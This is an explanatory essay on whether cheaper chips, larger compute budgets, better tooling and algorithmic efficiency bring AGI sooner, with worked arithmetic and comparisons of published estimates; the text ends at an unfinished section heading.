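# Does progress in hardware and tooling make near-term AGI development slower or faster?

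## What the question asks, and what a forecaster needs to know first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasts of when it will arrive rely on the inputs to AI research: computer chips, learning algorithms, programming tools, and researchers. Chips have been getting cheaper for decades, algorithms and tools have improved, and far more people now work in the field. Most forecasters think all these trends bring AGI closer, but there are also arguments that each can delay it. Some people think gradual trends matter less than the chance of a sudden acceleration.

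In practice the question comes up one development at a time. A manufacturer sells a cheaper chip, a company releases a better coding tool, a research group finds a way to train the same model with half the computation, or the field doubles in size. A forecaster then has to estimate whether AGI is nearer, and by how much. The direction is often easy to guess, but the size is harder because each development affects the date only indirectly. A cheaper chip has to lead to larger experiments or training runs, and those have to produce a better model. Some of the effect can be lost at each step.

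### How companies make and improve a model

To make a model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, a developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers and feeds it enormous amounts of text, often with images and other data. In this stage, called pretraining, the model predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers when the prediction is wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good outputs. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

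Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in arithmetic operations. Training compute is spent on the run that produces the finished model. Kaplan puts it at under 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, for most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Companies also need inference compute to run the finished model, and experimental compute for trial runs that test researchers' ideas. Trial runs use a lot of compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Cheaper chips may therefore help the search for new methods more than they increase the size of the next model.

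Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues set that level at the pretraining loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Reaching GPT-2's loss took about 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, an average efficiency gain of roughly 2.5-fold a year.

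Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains with five times the compute and its algorithms have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 15-fold. Those are realistic yearly figures for the recent past. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives annual growth of fivefold for training compute and 2- to 6-fold for algorithmic efficiency, with 3 as the central estimate. The range for algorithms alone means that effective compute could have grown anywhere from 10- to 30-fold a year.

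Research labour is the work of finding and testing improvements, whether people or AI systems do it. If 100 engineers get tools that make each of them 1.6 times as fast, the company has something like the labour of 160. How much faster its models then improve depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent, with other inputs held fixed. If the elasticity of the rate of algorithmic progress to experimental compute were 0.5 (an invented figure), one percent more compute would make progress half a percent faster, and doubling compute would make it about 41 percent faster, since 2^0.5 is 1.41. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, so if progress affected a further output with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling compute would raise that output by only about 19 percent.

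The shrinkage is large in actual estimates too. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, estimates that AI tools speed up engineering work 1.6-fold but AI progress as a whole only 1.15- or 1.2-fold. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, and algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute as well as labour. Algorithmic progress in turn makes up perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress, and larger training runs and more data supply the rest. These figures are one observer's judgements, but adjusting an AGI date by the full 1.6-fold would ignore all of these steps.

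### Date, pace and abruptness

"Does this make AGI development faster?" can be about whether AGI arrives sooner, whether AI improves faster in the meantime, or whether the last stretch of development is more sudden. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Suppose, for illustration, that today's systems score 0 on a capability scale and AGI scores 100. At 10 points a year, AGI arrives in year 10. Cheaper chips might raise the pace to 12.5 points a year and bring AGI forward to year 8, with progress just as smooth. Now suppose instead that progress runs at 5 points a year for seven years, and then a new method covers the remaining 65 points in a few months. AGI arrives in year 7, sooner than on either of the other paths, even though progress was slower in every earlier year. Someone extrapolating in year 6 would have expected AGI to take another 14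 years.

One development can move the date of AGI and the abruptness of its arrival in different directions. Heavy investment in chips today probably brings AGI forward, but it may also make progress more gradual, since developers use new capacity as it appears. A long halt to large training runs while chip factories keep working could delay AGI but make the final stage of progress faster. This is because of a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing capacity that a new algorithm could suddenly put to use. Progress could also become abrupt through self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI improves AI faster without more people or hardware.

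Published forecasts need reading with the same care. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 percent that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Skilled generalist forecasters gave 8 percent. Because the question was about pace, a forecaster could answer "8 percent" and still expect AGI by 2030 if they thought the old pace was fast enough to get there. The same report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from a stall in progress to systems that match human remote workers. The scenarios leave open whether AI reaches those levels evenly or mostly in the final twelve months.

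### Faster than what?

Any claim that an input speeds things up compares the world with an alternative. The two usual alternatives, one in which the input stayed the same and one in which it followed its trend, give very different answers.

A forecaster might believe that AGI needs 3,375 times today's effective compute (a number chosen for easy arithmetic). If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches that level in exactly three years. If training compute stayed at today's level and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, it would take about 7.4 years, so growth in training compute saves more than four years. But news that training compute will again grow fivefold next year should not change the forecast, which already assumed that growth. If the forecaster instead learns that growth will rise to sixfold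 a year and stay there, the date moves about ten weeks earlier.

The most common way to count hardware twice is to extend a trend line through past AI capabilities and then subtract a year "because chips keep getting cheaper." The trend already reflects falling chip prices, because cheaper chips helped produce the models on the line. A new chip that arrives on schedule should therefore not change a trend forecast, unless the forecaster had allowed for some chance that it would not arrive. If the chip fails to arrive, the forecast date should move later.

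The standstill comparison also has a problem, because algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in compute. If compute were frozen, researchers could run fewer experiments and algorithms would improve more slowly, so the 7.4 years above is too short. Some algorithmic gains also appear only in large runs. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. It might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and 4-fold in a run of 10^25. Most of that fourfold gain would be missing if compute had not grown. A forecaster can count the gain under algorithms or under compute, but counting it under both would be an error.

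Whether progress counts as faster or slower depends on which trend it is compared with. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering) appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A year that added 10 points would be slower than the overall trend but faster than the non-reasoning one.

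### Where the dispute comes from

The argument over which input matters is older than the name "artificial intelligence". Alan Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and estimated what a machine would need to play it well. He doubted that it would need more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, and he thought existing machines were probably fast enough, since their components worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He considered the problem "mainly one of programming". At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that about sixty people might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

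In today's terms, Turing thought that hardware was nearly sufficient, that research labour was scarce, and that a learning algorithm could save labour. Developers did end up teaching their machines, but Turing underestimated how much teaching they would need. He guessed it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the public internet holds about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and that training sets already approach this size. Saving programmers' time this way took more computation than Turing thought necessary.

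Hans Moravec, a student of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, took the opposite view of hardware. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations to a million-pixel image every second. The PDP-10 computer he used took 160 seconds to apply one, making it 1.6 million times slower, or 160,000 times after a tenfold allowance for work a computer could skip. He blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress, because it led researchers to spend their effort looking for economical methods that might not exist instead of trying rival schemes to see which worked. More power could also reduce programmers' labour by making it practical to use Lisp, a high-level language that was easier to program in than hand-written machine code but ran 10 to 100 times slower.

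In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy replied that the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and that current ideas might fail even with a billion times the power. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase Moravec wanted. For a forecaster, this concession matters more than the disagreement. Whether more hardware gets researchers to AI sooner is a separate question from whether old hardware would have been enough in principle, and McCarthy and Moravec were not far apart on the first.

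In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough. He wrote that most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were needed, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. If that is right, a forecaster learns little from the price of chips. Moravec held that computing power sets the pace, which let him predict dates, but he later pushed them back. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) wrote that his estimate of the power needed rose from 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s to 10^14 in the 1990s. His expected date moved from about ten years away, given an Apollo-scale effort, to about 2030 on a personal computer. Several supercomputers had passed his 1980s estimate of 10^13 by the early 2000s without producing human-level AI, though he pointed out that robotics researchers could not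 use them.

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) lists factors that could speed up or slow down AI development. Its accelerators include more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, and the incentives to profit and to be first. Its "speed bumps" are an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and a loss of willingness to build AI. The list is still a fair place to start, but it doesn't estimate how large each effect is. Its entries also overlap, since more hardware and an end to Moore's law are largely opposite changes in the same variable.

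### Which AGI

Which input deserves the most attention depends on how a forecaster defines AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones the rest of the economy needs. AI might improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of coding and mathematics, but slowly at other tasks because data is scarce. A forecaster who defines AGI as a system that can take over AI research should therefore watch algorithms and experimental compute. If the definition covers nearly all intellectual work, the forecaster should also ask where the training data for law, management or teaching will come from.

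The answer changes again if AGI must also do physical work. Even in the fastest of the OECD's scenarios, robots mostly trail humans in 2030 because skill at one physical task carries over poorly to another. And if AGI must actually be doing the work, not just be able to do it, regulation and habit matter as much as chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely.

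Cost is the condition forecasters most easily overlook. Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable only when AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. Suppose a system can do a researcher's week of work, but it uses $20,000 of inference compute and the researcher costs $10,000. The system already meets a definition that ignores cost, and it would meet theirs if the price of inference compute halved, even with no change to the model.

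## Measure what cheaper compute adds

When compute gets cheaper, an AI company can do the same work for less money or more work for the same money. The leading companies have also raised their budgets as prices fell, so their computing capacity has grown through both progress in hardware and higher spending. A forecaster has to separate the two, because chips could keep getting cheaper after budgets stop growing.

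### Price, spending and time

The compute used in a training run is the product of the money spent on hardware, the hardware's price-performance (the calculations per second that one dollar buys), the length of the run in seconds, and utilisation (the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves). Increases in these factors therefore multiply. If a company spends twice as much on hardware that is 1.3 times better per dollar, and trains for 1.5 times as long at the same utilisation, it gets 3.9 times the compute.

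Epoch AI similarly broke down the growth in compute used for leading training runs since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. The product of these is about 3.6-fold, a little below Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.2-fold, because many models lack data on at least one factor. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for about a quarter. Utilisation may also have grown 1.1-fold a year, but that estimate comes from just 22 models.

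A chip that is 1.41 times faster but costs 1.41 times as much gives the buyer no extra performance per dollar, so chip speed alone doesn't measure price-performance. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while the cost of buying one doubled every 13 months. Performance therefore grew 2.52-fold a year and cost grew 1.90-fold, so price-performance grew about 1.33-fold a year (2.52 ÷ 1.90).

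If spending on the largest machine stopped rising, the computing power of leading machines would grow 1.33-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. A tenfold increase would then take eight years instead of two and a half. A forecaster who credits all of the 2.5-fold growth to better hardware overstates what hardware alone would deliver.

A company's total stock of chips responds to a spending freeze more slowly than its largest machine does, because last year's chips keep working. Suppose a company has been buying 2.5 times as much capacity each year as the year before, and then freezes its hardware budget. If prices keep falling and it retires nothing, its stock still grows 1.8-fold in the first year of the freeze, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. The old trend would have given it 1.4 times as much compute after one year and 3.7 times as much after three. Someone who checked the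 forecast a few months into a freeze would therefore see little sign that it was wrong.

Growth in the length of training runs should be treated separately because it will end before the other factors stop growing. If runs get 1.53 times longer each year, a three-month run becomes an eleven-month run in three years. A company that trains for that long finishes with a model built on year-old ideas and chips, and a competitor that started later could overtake it. A forecast that extends into the 2030s should reduce this growth factor to 1, meaning no further growth, within a few years.

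### Why the growth of the 2010s could not last

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton spent five to six days training AlexNet, the network that made deep learning the leading method for recognising images, on two graphics cards made for video games. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since AlexNet, or grown 11.5-fold a year. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

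Price-performance improving 1.33-fold a year would have increased training compute about fourfold over those five years. Most of the remaining growth came from using many more chips, running them for longer and moving to chips better suited to neural networks. A field that starts with two gaming cards can make these changes quickly, but only once. Sustaining 11.5-fold annual growth with runs of constant length would have required spending to rise about 8.6-fold a year. At that rate, spending on a single run would have grown from $1 million in 2018 to about $400 billion in 2024.

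Growth in compute did slow, and Our World in Data puts the average for notable models since 2010 at about 4.3-fold a year. Over eight years, 11.5-fold annual growth multiplies compute by 300 million and 4.3-fold growth by about 117,000, so a forecaster who extended the 2018 trend to 2026 would have overestimated compute by a factor of roughly 2,600. When growth depends on spending, a forecaster needs to check what the compute would cost at the end of the forecast.

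### How fast capacity is growing now

Epoch AI publishes most of the current estimates. Josh You tracks the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*) and company budgets (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Jason Li estimates the capacity to run agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

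| What is growing | Yearly growth | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | about 6-fold | 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 | Josh You |
| Total computing power of AI chips in existence | 3.3-fold | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold (doubling every 7 months) | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
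| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | latest year, 2026 estimate | Jason Li |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | since 2023 | Josh You |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | recent years | Josh You |

For a forecast that starts today, 2.5-fold is a better guide to growth in total capacity than 3.3-fold. The longer average includes the rush for Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Total capacity also cannot keep growing faster than sales for long. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has since slowed further, but calls it statistically insignificant. Any slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

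Data from a single quarter can mislead in the other direction. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Most of that increase came from higher production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of chips rose by about 65 percent, so the average chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful as before.

In the year that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold, computing capacity measured in operations grew 2.6-fold. The figure for agents is higher because running a model depends more on memory speed than training one does. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each piece, so faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic. The lower figure is the right one for forecasting the size of training runs, and the higher one is right for estimating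 how much work AI agents could do, including work on AI research.

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster than the world's supply of chips. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The capital spending of the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026, or roughly 1.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An AI developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while if the developer takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20 to 30 percent during that year. If the three started at 25 percent and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they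 would be using all of it in a little over three years, and after that their compute could grow no faster than the total.

### How companies divide their compute

More compute brings AGI closer only through what a company does with it. An estimated tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into other work, including experiments, training runs for models it never released and making synthetic training data. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* concludes that final runs also took a minority of this spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It compares each company's reported spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released a quarter later, since most of the spending comes before the release.

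A similar calculation shows that a final training run can be a small share of a company's compute spending. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best. If a run achieves 40 percent of that and an hour on one chip costs $2, then 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Both inputs are round assumptions. The total is 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A company in this position could double its largest run without buying more chips. If final runs take 10 percent of research compute, raising their share to 20 percent cuts the share left for other research from 90 percent to 80 percent, a reduction of only a ninth.

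The size of a company's newest model is a poor indicator of how much compute the company has. A developer that announces a training run five times larger than its last may have five times as many chips, or it may have moved chips from experiments to training. Moving chips doesn't increase the company's total compute. It brings the next model sooner but leaves less compute for the research behind later ones.

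Serving customers also uses some of the added compute. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for customers and 50 for research, including final training runs. Its capacity doubles, but customer demand rises by 150 percent and the company meets it in full. Customers now use 125 units, which leaves 75 for research. Research compute has grown by only half, so a forecaster who counted the whole increase as research would have overestimated the growth. To do this calculation with real numbers, a forecaster needs to know how each company divides its compute, which few disclose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report this division and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

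### What smaller training runs do to a forecast

Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train surprised people who had estimated their size from outside. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from chip purchases and prices, replied there that he had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 H100s. He now thinks 25,000 H100s more likely. He has also cut his estimate for the large model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 from 6 × 10^27 operations to 1.5 × 10^27. Those two figures aren't strictly comparable because they use different number formats.

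Many forecasts depend on guesses about training compute. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those models are the newest and strongest. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer publishes nothing, the compilers estimate compute from the hardware and how long it ran, or count the operations in the training updates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028. That range may prove correct, but it would not show how many highly capable models there are if developers can build them with less compute than expected.

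The disclosure changes how much of the past gain a forecaster credits to hardware, but not the trend of capability over time, since the scores and release dates are the same. Suppose a forecaster believed that effective compute had grown 100-fold over some period, with training compute growing 12-fold and algorithms improving about 8-fold. If training compute in fact rose only 3-fold and the estimate of the total still holds, algorithms must have improved about 33-fold. A halt in the growth of training runs would then have slowed progress less than the forecaster thought.

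Correcting the estimate of the best current model's compute also changes how much growth is still available. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks that this model used 4 × 10^26 operations, that AGI needs 1,000 times its effective compute, and that no run before 2032 can exceed 4 × 10^28 operations. Larger runs can then supply a factor of 100, and algorithms must supply the other factor of 10. If the model really used 10^26 operations, larger runs can supply a factor of 400, and algorithms need to supply only 2.5. Both corrections make AGI by a given date depend less on large new data centres.

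The statement covers most of Anthropic's models, but Nesov points out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26 FLOPs. It also may not apply to other companies. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Our World in Data estimates the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOPs, the highest of any model.

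Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one run, but would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The definition of training compute has also become uncertain. Epoch AI writes that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of the total when European legislators drafted the EU AI Act, whereas developers now also spend compute on steps that official counts often miss, such as using one model to generate training data for another. A forecaster should therefore follow a company's total research compute more closely than the size of its largest run.

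### What limits the benefit of cheaper chips

Cheaper chips add computing capacity only if the company is short of chips. Where electricity is the limit, the useful measure is computation per watt. A chip that costs half as much and draws the same power saves money, but a data centre with no spare electricity cannot run any more of them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100s, needs about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. If the largest site's power demand doubled every year from there, it would reach 35 gigawatts in five years, while all AI computing today draws only tens of gigawatts.

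AI processors have to be packaged with stacks of fast memory, so a shortage of packaging lines or memory holds up the supply of finished chips. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more. Martin Alderson, who writes a technology blog, found that the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. In a shortage like this, a cheaper manufacturing process may raise the seller's profit without lowering the buyer's price.

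More money cannot remove these limits quickly, because factories, power lines and data centres take years to build. Alderson names construction workers as another scarce input and expects relief only in 2028, when many new chip factories start production. A budget increase announced today may therefore add little compute next year and much more three years later, so forecasters should date the gain from when the chips will be running.

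Finance sets a slower limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to pay for further growth, and investors would have to believe that AI revenue will follow. Anthropic's annualized revenue, currently $40 billion, would reach $640 billion after two more years of fourfold growth. Cunningham and colleagues also list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute.

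Researchers also compete with customers for the same chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. This slows research in the short run, because chips that are serving customers can't be used for experiments. But customers also pay for the next generation of chips, so heavy demand can delay the next model and still bring AGI closer.

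Predictions that such limits would soon stop progress have a poor record. Soon after GPT-4's release, Brian, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that hardware gains were running out and that the chance of AGI by 2043 was below 5 percent. He quoted an estimate that a model with ten trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) would cost $30 billion and need more than two years on a million of Nvidia's A100 chips. He was right that the cost of hardware would become a main constraint. But the estimate assumed a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text, and developers got better results per dollar from other designs. The high cost of one design is therefore weak evidence about when AI will reach a given level of capability.

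### How far a slowdown would move the date

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve through research that needs growing compute. Since compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that time horizon grows in proportion to compute growth. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, in which growth slows, the model predicts that AI will reach a time horizon of one month at 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest.

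The delay is so long because slower compute growth holds back both training runs and algorithmic progress. In the earlier example, effective compute reaches the forecaster's threshold of 3,375 times today's level in three years if compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. Halving compute's growth rate on a logarithmic scale, to about 2.2-fold a year, extends the wait to 4.3 years if algorithms keep their pace. The wait is six years if algorithms slow down in proportion, as in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model.

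Their evidence for the link between compute and algorithms is thin. Both grew steadily for six years, so we can't tell from the data how much one depends on the other. Anything else that grew steadily, such as the number of researchers, would fit as well. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research enough to make up for missing compute. Anthropic's small training runs are evidence against the part of the model that depends on ever larger runs, but the company's total spending on compute has still quadrupled every year, so the part that depends on experiments may be sound. Until someone separates the two, a forecaster who expects compute growth to halve could use a range of 4.3 to six years. If AI is already doing much of the research, the wait could be shorter than 4.3 years.

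## Measure what better algorithms add, and whether cheap compute crowds them out

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of capability and dividing the training compute needed to reach it in an earlier year by the compute needed in a later one. If the requirement fell from 10^24 operations in 2023 to 10^23 in 2025, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year (the square root of 10).

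Cunningham and colleagues describe a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2. That is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, or a halving of training time about every nine months. But faster chips also shorten training time, so the figure may include hardware gains as well as better algorithms.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who writes teaching software for small models, reported in January 2026 that he could train a model to match GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. GPT-2's original training run cost about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes his conclusion that the cost fell 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI had used 32 chips for 168 hours, and Karpathy used 8 for about three hours, so he needed 221 times fewer chip-hours. The rest of the saving came from a lower price per chip-hour. His chips were also faster. Assuming each did four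 times as many operations per hour, the total number of operations fell only about 55-fold, or 1.8-fold a year.

A much higher rate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on the same hardware. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about 6.5-fold a year. Hans Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations. However, the contestants were tuning for a single target, and METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion.

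### Why the published estimates differ

Contests with fixed rules are rare for larger models, so researchers infer the gain from better algorithms from models that companies have already released. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation that predicts loss from model size, amount of training data and year. It counts the part of the improvement that depends on the year as algorithmic progress. This measure covers only pretraining and is now mainly useful as history.

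Whitfill and colleagues, whose model of compute slowdowns predicted long delays, measured algorithmic progress using time horizon instead of loss. They estimated how much time horizon rises with compute in two families of open models, and used this to convert the growth in time horizon since 2019 into growth in effective compute. They then divided by the growth in training compute to get the algorithmic gain. This method captures some of the progress in post-training, the stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning.

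In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that the score equals k × log(training compute) + b, where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Their average for k was 0.168, so the yearly gain in compute efficiency was e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. The result depends heavily on k, which they could estimate only from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The k from Llama 2 gives a fourfold gain, while the smaller k from Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain, because a smaller k means that less of the past improvement came from compute and more from algorithms.

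Anson Ho's own best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is higher still. He tried to account for all of post-training, for which developers publish little compute data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to train a model to a given capability level falls. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to larger runs.

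| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 | Time horizon, 2019–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Combined benchmarks, leading models |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training, including post-training |
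| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | Catching up to a given capability, 2023–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold at large scale, 1.3-fold at small scale | depends on extrapolation | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |

Catching up is easier than reaching a capability for the first time, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capability of Google's BERT model with 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. MIRI's figures are therefore of little use for forecasting the first AGI, and more useful for estimating how soon other developers could follow.

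Prices are an even worse guide to algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites falls of 9- to 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed capability, but these also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in what companies charge, and extra training compute used to make models cheaper to run.

Most of the estimates based on released models also assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. When an efficient developer releases its first model, the data can look like a year of rapid progress for the whole field. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this problem, the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate by Ho and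 colleagues, or it could be faster.

Whether algorithmic efficiency grows threefold or tenfold a year changes a forecast less than it seems to. In the earlier example, AGI needed 3,375 times today's effective compute, and training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Raising only the algorithmic rate to tenfold brings AGI in 2.1 years instead of three. But suppose the 3,375 came from judging that AGI is three more years of the recent trend away (15 × 15 × 15). If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, three years of that trend is 125,000-fold (50 × 50 × 50), and the date doesn't change. The rate does affect the date when one input leaves its trend. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept their pace, AGI would take 7.4 years at the threefold rate (to reach 3,375-fold) and 5.1 years at the tenfold rate (to reach 125,000-fold).

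### Gains that depend on the size of the run

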